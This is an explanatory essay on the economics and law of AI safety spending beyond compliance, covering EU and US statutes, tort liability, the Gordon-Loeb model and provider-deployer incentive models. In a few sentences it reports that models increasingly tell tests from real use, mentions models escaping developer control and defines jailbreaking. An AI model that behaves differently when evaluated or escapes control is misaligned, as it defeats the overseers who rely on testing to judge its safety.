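# Does AI Safety Investment Pay? Liability, Litigation and Reputation as Incentives to Go Beyond Compliance

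## What AI firms must test, and the claim that doing more pays

A company has trained a new AI model, run every test the law requires and obtained acceptable results, so it may release the model tomorrow. Its safety staff would like another month of testing, which would take their time and a good deal of computing power, and lose the company a month of sales. The law does not require the extra testing, so the company's managers have to decide whether it is worth the money.

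One argument for spending on safety appeals to the company's own interest. A firm whose AI system fails may face lawsuits, a lower share price and the loss of customers, and a firm that expects such losses has a reason to spend money on avoiding them. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung make the legal part of this argument, which concerns tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. They point out that US courts usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability. A developer that passed every required test can therefore still lose in court, and that risk can push it to do more than regulators ask. Still, they would probably choose regulation over lawsuits if only one could be used to govern advanced AI.

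### Who can do what about safety

The provider is the firm that develops an AI model, and the deployer is the firm that uses the model in a product or service. If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a language model it rents from an AI laboratory, the laboratory is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Some firms are both. OpenAI, for example, rents out its models and also uses them in ChatGPT.

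A provider has the wider choice of precautions. Before release, it can test whether the model can do dangerous things and try to make it misbehave (adversarial testing). It can remove harmful material from the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also release the model in stages, starting with a small group of users, or withhold it altogether. After release, it can filter inputs and outputs and monitor for abuse, provided the model still runs on servers it controls. A provider that has published its model for anyone to download has mostly given up the ability to filter and monitor its use.

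The bank has less control than the laboratory over the model itself, but more over how it is used. It usually cannot see the training data or change how the model learned to behave. But it can choose which model to rent, test it on the questions its own customers ask, keep it out of loan decisions, and switch it off. The laboratory may not know that the bank has connected the model to its payment system.

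It is not obvious how much another month of testing would help. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Tests do sometimes change what a firm releases, then, but the report also warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes it easier for testers to miss a dangerous ability. A month of repeating the same tests may therefore be much less useful than a month of new tests or monitoring.

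### What the law requires in December 2026

Three laws matter most to a company releasing a very large general-purpose model: the European Union's AI Act, amended in July 2026; California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to test their models (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). The two American statutes mostly require them to publish and report (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

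| Law and whom it covers | Duty to test | Duty to publish or report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Document the adversarial testing; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
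| California SB 53: frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No particular test; the firm must follow its own published framework | Publish the framework, and a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027): same revenue threshold | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected statement |

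The EU defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread at scale and significantly harm, for instance, public health or security. The duty applies whether a provider sells the model or places it on the market "free of charge", according to Springlex's text of the definition. Article 55 refers to standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", and providers may for now rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The article does not list tests or set a minimum duration or pass mark. Because the protocols must reflect the state of the art, a provider may be in breach if it skips a test that other laboratories have come to treat as normal. In Europe, the further month in the example could therefore already be compulsory, depending on what the staff mean to do with it.

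The maximum European penalty is also much larger. Article 101 of the Act, in its 2024 text, sets the ceiling shown in the table, which is €600 million for a provider with €20 billion in turnover.

The AI Act also sets testing duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. The July amendment, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, delayed these duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring software and similar uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also confirmed a grace period, under which a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same design afterwards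 without meeting the new requirements. A provider that thoroughly tests its hiring software for reliability this month is therefore doing so voluntarily, although the original timetable would have made such testing mandatory four months ago.

One new EU rule took effect on schedule on 2 December 2026, when the Act began to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, set different tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so a firm does not violate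 this rule by choosing a poorly safeguarded image generator and using it lawfully.

SB 53 works differently. It covers "frontier" models, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it then responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. Legislators left the content to the developer, so on a plain reading, one that describes a modest testing programme and carries it out has complied.

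That gives companies an incentive to promise less, and a careful lawyer might well advise it. Suppose the company's framework commits it to four weeks of outside testing before each release. If it releases after three, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. A competitor whose framework doesn't specify a testing period can release after three weeks without risking that penalty. The company can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

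The subject matter is narrow too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that an AI model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes a chatbot that encourages one user to harm himself and a model that gives thousands of people slightly wrong tax advice.

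New York's legislators copied most of this. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten matters, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements later. The Attorney General has set up a unit to enforce the Act, and registration of developers has opened, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November. The amendment sharply cut the original penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53's maximum also started at $10 million, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. For the smallest firm over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Several violations could add up to more, but fines of this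 size would hardly determine whether a large laboratory pays for another month of testing.

Neither state requires an outsider to check the work. Illinois will be the first to do so. Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law in July 2026 that requires independent audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Wilson Sonsini says the auditor must judge whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements, which is a different question from whether the model is safe. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a New York bill that would require audits by state-licensed firms, but it was still a proposal in November.

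The three AI laws require very little of the bank. The state laws apply to developers, and the EU has postponed its duties for both deployers and providers of high-risk systems. Banking, consumer and discrimination law still apply to the bank's chatbot as they would to any other software, but none of the AI laws yet requires the bank to test the chatbot before customers use it.

### Where compliance ends

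Basic compliance testing is only the testing and documentation that the law requires of a firm. Beyond-compliance investment is the money, staff and computing power a firm devotes to safety, or the delay it accepts for safety, when no law in force requires it. The extra month of work by the company with the finished model counts as beyond-compliance investment in California unless the company has promised that month in its own framework, and in the EU unless the work is already part of the state of the art.

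What counts as going beyond compliance changes over time. According to the preamble to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Writing one was beyond-compliance investment in 2025, but it is now compliance for a large developer in California. Frameworks are also hard to classify, because a promise the firm was free not to make becomes a legal duty once the firm publishes it. Such a promise is best classified by looking at the decision to make it. No law dictated how much testing the framework would contain, so a firm that adopted a demanding one, and keeps it when it could lawfully weaken it, has chosen to do more than it had to.

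Complying with the two state laws does not protect a firm from being sued, because both leave a developer's duties under other law unchanged. New York's provision appears in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). The New York Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it preserves their existing rights.

### The economic case in four premises

For the further month to pay for itself, four things have to be true.

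1. AI failures cause large losses.
2. Enough of the loss falls on the firm that could have prevented it.
3. Extra safety work reduces that loss by more than it costs.
4. Managers see this and act on it.

The first premise concerns harm to anyone, including users, bystanders, other businesses and the firm itself. News reports of AI accidents and large damages claims are mainly relevant to this premise, but people can easily mistake them for evidence that safety pays.

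The slide doesn't address who pays for the harm. The internalised share is the fraction of the total harm that the responsible firm pays for, and it can be close to zero however large the harm. If thieves use an AI model to steal $1,000 from each of 10,000 people, and no victim ever learns that a model was involved, the provider pays none of the $10 million loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues use a similar case, a stolen bank password, to show how hard it can be for a victim to connect an injury to a developer. They add that a court cannot collect more than a company has, which matters most for the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses. The loss can also fall on the wrong firm. When a rented model gives a bank's customers false information, the customers may leave the bank, while the laboratory that could have fixed the fault in training keeps its other clients.

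The comparison of costs and savings also depends on the internalised share, the part of the loss that the firm itself bears. Economists measure the danger of a failure by its expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by its cost. Testing can lower the probability, and monitoring after release can lower the cost by catching trouble early. But a profit-seeking firm compares the cost of a month of testing, including the sales it gives up while it waits, with the reduction in its own expected loss, not everyone's. It may therefore decide against a month of testing that would be worthwhile for society.

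Even where the month would pay, someone in the company has to know it and have the authority to act. The people who see the test results may not set the release date, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may care little about a lawsuit that will reach court in five years. A firm that skips a profitable precaution out of ignorance or haste is losing its own money, so better evidence might change its decision. Evidence may not be enough where the internalised share is low, because managers can understand the figures and still release the model when most of the harm lands on other people.

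## How much safety a profit-seeking firm buys

Suppose a firm's managers know the risks and costs and care only about profit. Each extra dollar spent on testing or monitoring lowers the chance of a failure, but usually by less than the dollar before it, because staff fix the easy faults first. The firm stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected losses by less than a dollar. How much it spends depends on how much spending reduces the risk and how much of the harm the firm would have to pay for.

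### The firm's choice

Write x for the firm's beyond-compliance investment, p(x) for the chance of a failure once the firm has spent x, L for the total harm the failure would do to everybody, and s for the internalised share. The firm chooses the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

x + s·p(x)·L

The first term is the cost of the extra safety work, and the second is the firm's share of the expected loss. A planner who counted everyone's losses equally would use the same formula with s = 1.

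The sum is smallest where the last dollar spent on safety reduces the firm's own expected loss by exactly one dollar. In symbols, −s·p′(x)·L = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of failure changes with spending. If even the first dollar saves the firm less than a dollar, the firm does only what the law requires.

In an invented example, a company has finished its basic compliance testing but still faces a 20% chance each year of a failure that would do $100 million of harm, so its expected loss is $20 million. Spending x million dollars more would cut the chance to 20%/(1 + 0.5x). The first extra million lowers it to 13.3%, which saves $6.7 million in expected harm. The second million saves $3.3 million, the third $2 million, the fourth $1.3 million and the fifth only $0.95 million, which is less than it costs. A company that pays for all the harm therefore stops partway through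 the fifth million, at $4.32 million. Its extra safety spending plus expected loss is then $10.65 million, down from $20 million.

Here is the same company with different internalised shares:

| Internalised share | Extra safety spending | Remaining chance of failure | Total expected cost to the firm | Total expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.32m | 6.3% | $10.65m | $10.65m |
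| 0.5 | $2.47m | 8.9% | $6.94m | $11.42m |
| 0.25 | $1.16m | 12.6% | $4.32m | $13.81m |
| 0.1 | nothing | 20% | $2.00m | $20.00m |

If the company bears a tenth or less of the harm, it spends nothing extra on safety. Its first dollar would prevent $10 of expected harm but save the company at most $1, so the company would gain nothing. Its share can be that low when victims cannot trace their injuries to the firm, damages exceed the firm's assets, or customers never hear of a failure. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise argues that a firm may be rational to spend too little on protection against hacking when the losses fall on others.

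Raising the share of the harm a firm pays for matters much more when that share is low. Raising it from a tenth to a quarter makes society as a whole $6.19 million better off. Raising it from a half to the whole adds only $0.77 million, because the extra spending goes on precautions that prevent barely more harm than they cost. On this curve, a legal system that makes firms pay for half the harm they do gets most of the benefit of one that makes them pay for all of it, though a different curve could give a different answer.

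The example also shows that beyond-compliance investment can fall while safety improves, which makes it an awkward thing to measure. Suppose the share is a half and a new law requires $2 million of the extra work, which is as useful as the work the company would have chosen. The company still spends $2.47 million in total, but only $0.47 million now goes beyond compliance. If the law requires $3 million, total spending rises by $0.53 million and voluntary spending falls to zero.

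### Is there a ceiling on the safety budget?

At full internalisation the company spends 21.6% of the $20 million it would otherwise expect to lose. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) studied how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of data, such as a customer list, weighing the spending against the reduction in expected loss, as above. For two families of curves linking spending to the chance of a breach, they proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing more.

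The curve in the example belongs to the part of their first family where the ceiling is only 25%. The company would reach that ceiling if its internalised share were 0.4, because it would then spend $2 million against its own expected loss of $8 million.

The ceiling is a percentage of the firm's own expected loss, so it falls as the firm bears a smaller share of the harm. If its curve belongs to either family, a firm that pays for a tenth of the harm can never justify spending more than about 4% of the total expected harm. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) later showed, in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, that counting outsiders' losses raises the socially best spending by at most 37% of those expected losses. In the example where the firm bears half the harm, outsiders' expected loss is $10 million, so the firm could be underspending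 by up to $3.7 million, though the actual shortfall is $1.85 million.

The 37% figure depends on several assumptions, so it isn't a general rule for safety budgets. Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral firm, which means it regards a 1% chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. They exclude catastrophic losses because few decision-makers would be risk-neutral about those. They also assume that the firm already has some security and can add to it in small amounts, each of which helps a little. A laboratory that must build a secure testing facility before it can run any useful tests doesn't fit that assumption, and fixed costs of this kind can raise the optimal spending above 37%.

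The result also depends on the two families of curves. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found other curves that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's general conditions and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition about smoothness, the figure came arbitrarily close to 100%. To see why, suppose $19 million of work would eliminate an expected loss of $20 million, and half the work would eliminate half of it. The firm should then do all the work, spending 95% of the expected loss.

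Willemson adds that there is no reason to assume either of the original families describes any real security problem. This seems the more serious difficulty for AI, because a firm would need to know how much a month of testing lowers the chance of a failure it may never have seen.

 Gordon and Loeb themselves concede that there is no simple procedure for estimating the probabilities.

Their finding that a firm should not always spend most on its weakest system may be more useful than the ceiling. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. In that example, $100,000 of security would cut a 50% chance to 25%, but a 90% chance only to 81%. If AI safeguards behave the same way, a firm might spend less on safety for a chatbot that users can nearly always trick than for one with moderate weaknesses,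 unless it withdraws the weaker one.

### When a provider and its deployers share the work

The formula covers a single firm, but in practice a provider and the deployers that rent its model can each make the product safer, and each may hope that the other will. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one provider and several competing deployers. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. A customer asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers.

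The firms move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to add to the provider's safety work.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

At each step, the firms anticipate the later steps. Safety investment here means collecting data and training the model on it to reduce its harmful errors. The provider's training benefits every deployer. A deployer's own training suits its business better but doesn't benefit the other deployers.

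When an accident happens, only the deployers lose reputation or face regulatory penalties. The provider loses nothing directly when the chatbot misleads a traveller. It still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and the provider can charge them more for it. A laboratory may therefore invest in safety in response to lawsuits and bad publicity that affect only its customers.

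Each deployer has a target for the total safety of its product and adds to the provider's safety work until it reaches that target. The target is higher when accidents cost more and lower when training costs more. If the provider does a little more, the deployers do that much less, and the product's total safety doesn't change. Total safety rises only once the provider's work alone exceeds the target.

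Competition pushes that target above the level that would maximise the industry's profits. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. In Tsoy's formulas, with five deployers whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a deployer that reduces its accident costs takes $4 from its rivals for every $7 it gains. The industry gains only $3, but the deployer bases its decision on the $7, so it spends more on safety than the five would choose if they could agree on a common budget.

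The deployers may still spend too little. Industry profit doesn't include the value that customers get from the products. When Tsoy adds it, the deployers overspend only if there are enough of them and their products are close enough substitutes. Even this broader measure omits the direct harm that accidents do to customers. But adding rivals also lowers each deployer's target, because it has fewer sales and so less to gain from preventing accidents.

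The provider may invest too little in safety because it collects only part of the value it creates. Suppose further safety training would cost the provider $4 million and raise the profits of each of five agencies by $1 million. The training is worth doing, since the total gain is $5 million. But the provider has to pay for it before negotiating fees. If it has the same bargaining power as each agency and charges a flat subscription, it recovers only half the gain, or $2.5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would together be willing to cover the $1.5 million shortfall, but they negotiate separately, and no single negotiation produces that payment. Charging by the amount of text processed makes the problem worse, because those fees also discourage the agencies from using the model.

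A provider does not always underinvest in safety. Its return on safety investment grows with the number of deployers, and with enough of them it may invest so much that the deployers add nothing themselves. Competition among deployers then also raises the amount they will pay for safety, which can offset the provider's weak bargaining position.

Suppose the law sets a minimum level of safety for the finished product. If the minimum is below the deployers' target, nothing changes, because they already planned to exceed it and the provider knows that. If it is above the target, the deployers raise safety to the legal minimum, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum imposed on the provider can also leave the product no safer. As long as the provider's required work falls short of the deployers' target, the deployers cut their own work to match, so the law only changes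 who does the work. Very strict rules also reduce profits and may lead deployers to give up the model or the provider to leave the market.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If lawmakers transfer some of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's safety investment changes. This result holds only if the provider and the deployer bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. Liability added to what the deployers already face increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

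These results apply to everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become predictably rarer with more training data. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that deployers are alike, that accidents cost them little compared with their margins, and that none can use AI to drive the others out of business, which excludes scandals that ruin a firm. Finally, he assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. A regulator whose audits cannot distinguish a safe model from one that recognises when it is being tested would achieve less than the formulas imply.

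### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

The finding that a low minimum does nothing conflicts with a better-known result. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that a weak rule aimed only at deployers can leave a product less safe than no rule at all. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026, and the general press covered it in articles such as *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026).

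In the simplest version, one provider and one deployer first agree how to split the revenue. The provider then invests in the model's safety, and the deployer adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue rises in proportion to its final safety. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which two firms split evenly. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625 on safety, for a profit of 0.1875.

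Now the law requires the deployer to bring the finished product up to 0.49, slightly less than the two firms were already achieving. The provider can stop investing, because the deployer must reach 0.49 by itself or abandon the product. The deployer does so, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The deployer spends about 0.240 and receives 0.245 in revenue, so it barely breaks even. The provider also receives 0.245 without investing anything, up from its old profit of 0.1875.

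The fall can be larger than that. On these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and a minimum just above 0.375 reduces its safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum makes the product less safe however the firms split the revenue, provided each gets a share. The harmful range is wider when the provider takes a larger share. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* quotes Laufer calling the provider's conduct "free-riding behavior". In an article for Fast Company Middle East, he applies the argument to a company that builds software for clinical notes on another firm's model and has to do more while the developer does less.

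The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about an unregulated deployer. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives from the provider. If the provider contributes 0.1 less, the finished product is 0.1 less safe and the provider loses revenue, so it has a reason to keep investing. A legal minimum removes that reason by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, deployers aim for a target level of safety and make up the shortfall even without regulation, so a minimum below that target gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

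The timing of the bargain matters too, especially for stricter rules. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the firms agree on the split before either invests, so a provider that leaves the work to the deployer keeps its full share. In Tsoy's paper, the provider negotiates its fee after investing, so if it has done little, the deployers face higher costs and will pay less for the model.

Neither paper tests its assumption on real firms, and both kinds of deployer probably exist. A bank that will not launch a chatbot until it passes a fixed set of tests behaves like one of Tsoy's travel agencies. A bank that gives one compliance officer two weeks to check whatever model it receives is closer to Laufer and colleagues' deployer. Tsoy's more reassuring result also requires that deployers can fix the gaps a provider leaves. Since a bank usually cannot retrain a model it rents, some of those gaps will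 remain in the product.

A rule can backfire only if it binds deployers but leaves providers free to cut back on safety. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers, so they do not meet this condition. But PYMNTS notes that American states have mostly focused on particular uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, healthcare and insurance. Weak rules of this kind could backfire.

Laufer and colleagues also found that safety rules covering both firms can raise both firms' profits. In the numerical example, if the law requires the provider to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, safety doubles and, with an even split, each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could in principle have agreed to this without a law, but once the provider had invested, the deployer would have earned more by breaking its promise and adding less safety, so they needed the law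 to make the promise enforceable. It might therefore make sense for a firm to lobby for a stricter safety rule than it would follow on its own, as long as its customers pay more for a safer product.

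## When the law makes a firm pay for harm

How much of the harm a firm pays for depends largely on who can sue it and what they have to prove. Courts use several liability rules, which reward different behaviour even when every victim sues. The company in the earlier example has a 20% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. It would spend $4.32 million on extra safety under strict liability, but might spend $2 million, or nothing, under a negligence rule.

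### Negligence and the Hand formula

Most American accident claims are for negligence. The victim has to show that the firm took less than reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution if B < P·L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss the accident would cause. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually read P as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident.

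Each of the company's first four million dollars of extra safety work prevents more harm than it costs, so the formula requires all four. A judge who knew the whole curve would set due care at $4.32 million, the best level for society.

Judges don't have such a curve. They usually hear about one or two precautions that the victim's lawyer says the firm should have taken, and about what other firms do. Suppose the court sets the standard at $2 million because that is what competitors spend. The company then spends exactly $2 million. If it spent slightly less, it would face about $10 million a year in expected damages. Spending more would save it nothing, because it owes no damages once it meets the standard. A 10% chance of failure remains, and the victims bear the loss if one occurs.

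A court can also set the standard of care too high. If due care required $8 million of safety work, the company would comply, because its cheapest negligent option would cost $10.65 million in safety work and expected damages. If the standard were above $10.65 million, the company would instead spend $4.32 million on safety and pay damages for its accidents.

Following common industry practice does not always protect a firm from liability. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat owner at fault for carrying no working radio receiver, although most owners did without one. As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*, the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, already have potential legal force, because a court may use them to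 decide what was reasonable. English courts have been more lenient with professionals. Under the *Bolam* rule, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies to AI developers, a professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts and that stands up to logical scrutiny.

*Operational Agency* (2026) extends the tugboat reasoning to a laboratory's own records, so that a developer that has safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them. This seems right, but it can also make testing legally risky. A laboratory that runs the extra month of tests, finds a danger and releases anyway has created the best evidence against itself, which it would not have done if it had skipped the tests. Courts can also treat the failure to test as careless, but the victim must then show what the missing tests would have found.

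### Strict liability

Under strict liability the company pays for its accidents however careful it was, so it spends $4.32 million regardless of what a judge would consider reasonable. The company, rather than the court, needs to know which precautions were available, and it has a continuing reason to look for new ones.

The liability rule also affects whether the company releases the model at all. Suppose the release is worth $8 million a year to the company, before safety costs, and nothing to anyone else. Under the $2 million negligence standard, the company releases the model and gains $6 million, while victims can expect to lose $10 million. Under strict liability, the release would cost the company at least $10.65 million, so it does not release the model. But strict liability can also block a release that would benefit society. If customers got another $5 million of value that the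 company could not charge for, society would gain from the release, but the company would still reject it.

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify, particularly if models become able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. But they note that judges rarely add to the list and usually decline to apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it or otherwise given up control. That second limit might protect a developer that publishes its model for download.

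### Defective products

Product liability is a third route, and American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a bottle with cracked glass, and the maker is liable however careful it was. In most states, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. A product can also be defective because the maker gave inadequate warnings. Complaints about AI models mostly concern design or warnings, where liability is nominally strict but the test is close to negligence.

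In a design case, lawyers argue about whether an age check, or a filter that interrupts conversations about suicide, would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. A long testing programme does little to help the company if a rival's chatbot had the filter and its own did not. Design claims therefore mainly give companies a reason to add visible safeguards, especially ones that competitors have shown to be practical. Companies can guard against warning claims more easily, since a disclaimer costs almost nothing.

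### Compliance as a minimum and as a defence

When courts treat compliance with a safety rule as a minimum, a firm that breaks the rule will probably lose a negligence suit, but a firm that obeys it may also lose. US courts normally take this approach unless a statute specifies otherwise. When compliance is a defence, obeying the rule defeats the claim. The table compares the outcomes for the firm, assuming that every victim with a valid claim collects damages.

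| Liability rule | Extra safety spending | Remaining chance of failure | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the statutory tests is a complete defence | nothing | 20% | $20m |
| Negligence, with due care at $2m | $2m | 10% | $10m |
| Negligence, with due care at $4.32m | $4.32m | 6.3% | $6.3m |
| Strict liability | $4.32m | 6.3% | nothing |

Under a compliance defence, the safety level depends entirely on whoever writes the tests. The defence would do no harm if the statute already required the right $4.32 million of work. But under California's SB 53, each developer writes the framework it must follow. If following it were a defence, the developer would largely choose its own standard of care.

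A safe-harbour law protects firms from suits if they take specified precautions. Ohio passed one for data breaches in 2018. A business whose security programme follows a recognised standard, such as NIST's, can use that as a defence against claims that its poor security caused a breach. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to firms that substantially follow NIST's AI framework, but only against state enforcement of that law. Some proposals go further. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against injury claims. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress the same year, would protect developers who publish specified documents about their models from many suits over errors made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use those models.

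Whether a safe harbour improves safety depends on how strong liability was before. Suppose the law frees a company from liability if it spends $2 million on extra safety work, and that companies accept the offer. A company that would otherwise pay for a quarter of the harm raises its spending from $1.16 million to $2 million, while one that would otherwise pay for half cuts its spending from $2.47 million to $2 million. A safe harbour is therefore easiest to defend where victims seldom win. The certainty also has some value to managers who cannot predict what a jury will consider reasonable.

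### What the victim has to prove

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the firm's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury, so a plainly careless firm can escape liability. Suppose a firm spent $2 million on safety and the court decides it should have spent $4.32 million. The extra safety work would have lowered the chance of failure from 10% to 6.3%, preventing only 37% of accidents. On those figures alone, every victim loses, and liability gives the firm no reason to do the extra work. The same is true of any precaution that would prevent fewer than half of the remaining accidents. A victim can still win with more specific evidence, such as logs of the model failing in exactly the way the skipped test was meant to detect.

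Getting that evidence from a language model is hard. The same prompt can produce different answers on different days, the company may have updated the model since the accident, and the company usually keeps the logs on its own servers.

A developer might also argue that the real cause of the harm was a user who misused the model by jailbreaking it, that is, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer could install weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect US courts to reject this defence. Misuse generally relieves a defendant of liability if it was unforeseeable, and the laboratories' own public warnings make it harder to call AI misuse unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse.

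### Small claims, contracts and arbitration

If a failure costs 100,000 people $1,000 each, few of them will hire a lawyer. If the company ends up paying for only a tenth of the $100 million in losses, its internalised share is 0.1 and it buys no extra safety. In theory, a court could correct this by multiplying the damages by ten. A class action, in which one case covers everyone, has much the same effect.

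Many companies use their terms of service to block class actions by requiring customers to bring disputes one at a time before an arbitrator. The US Supreme Court upheld such terms in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Arbitration is usually private, so other customers learn less about what went wrong. People who never agreed to the terms can still go to court if the model injures them and they can identify the firm.

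Contracts between companies also shift losses. Suppose a bank rents a model for $1 million a year under a contract that limits the laboratory's liability to one year's fees. If a fault in the model costs the bank $100 million, the laboratory pays 1% of the loss. Deployers use similar terms with their own customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported in October that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a contract can divide losses between provider and deployer but does nothing for the person harmed. It also describes a mismatch between blame and control, in which the employee who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the faulty memory system is not.

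Some contracts shift risk towards the provider. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright suits over its AI's output. Such a promise reassures buyers and gives the provider a direct reason to prevent the harm it covers.

### Harm larger than the firm

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 paper by the economist Steven Shavell, explains that such a firm takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity, because it can lose no more than its assets however much harm it causes.

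Lawfare compares the scale of possible AI disasters to that of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The policy writer Dean Ball imagined a cyberattack, carried out with an AI model, that does $5 trillion of damage when the model's developer is worth $800 billion. The developer could pay for at most 16% of the harm, and Ball concluded that it has little incentive to prevent such an attack.

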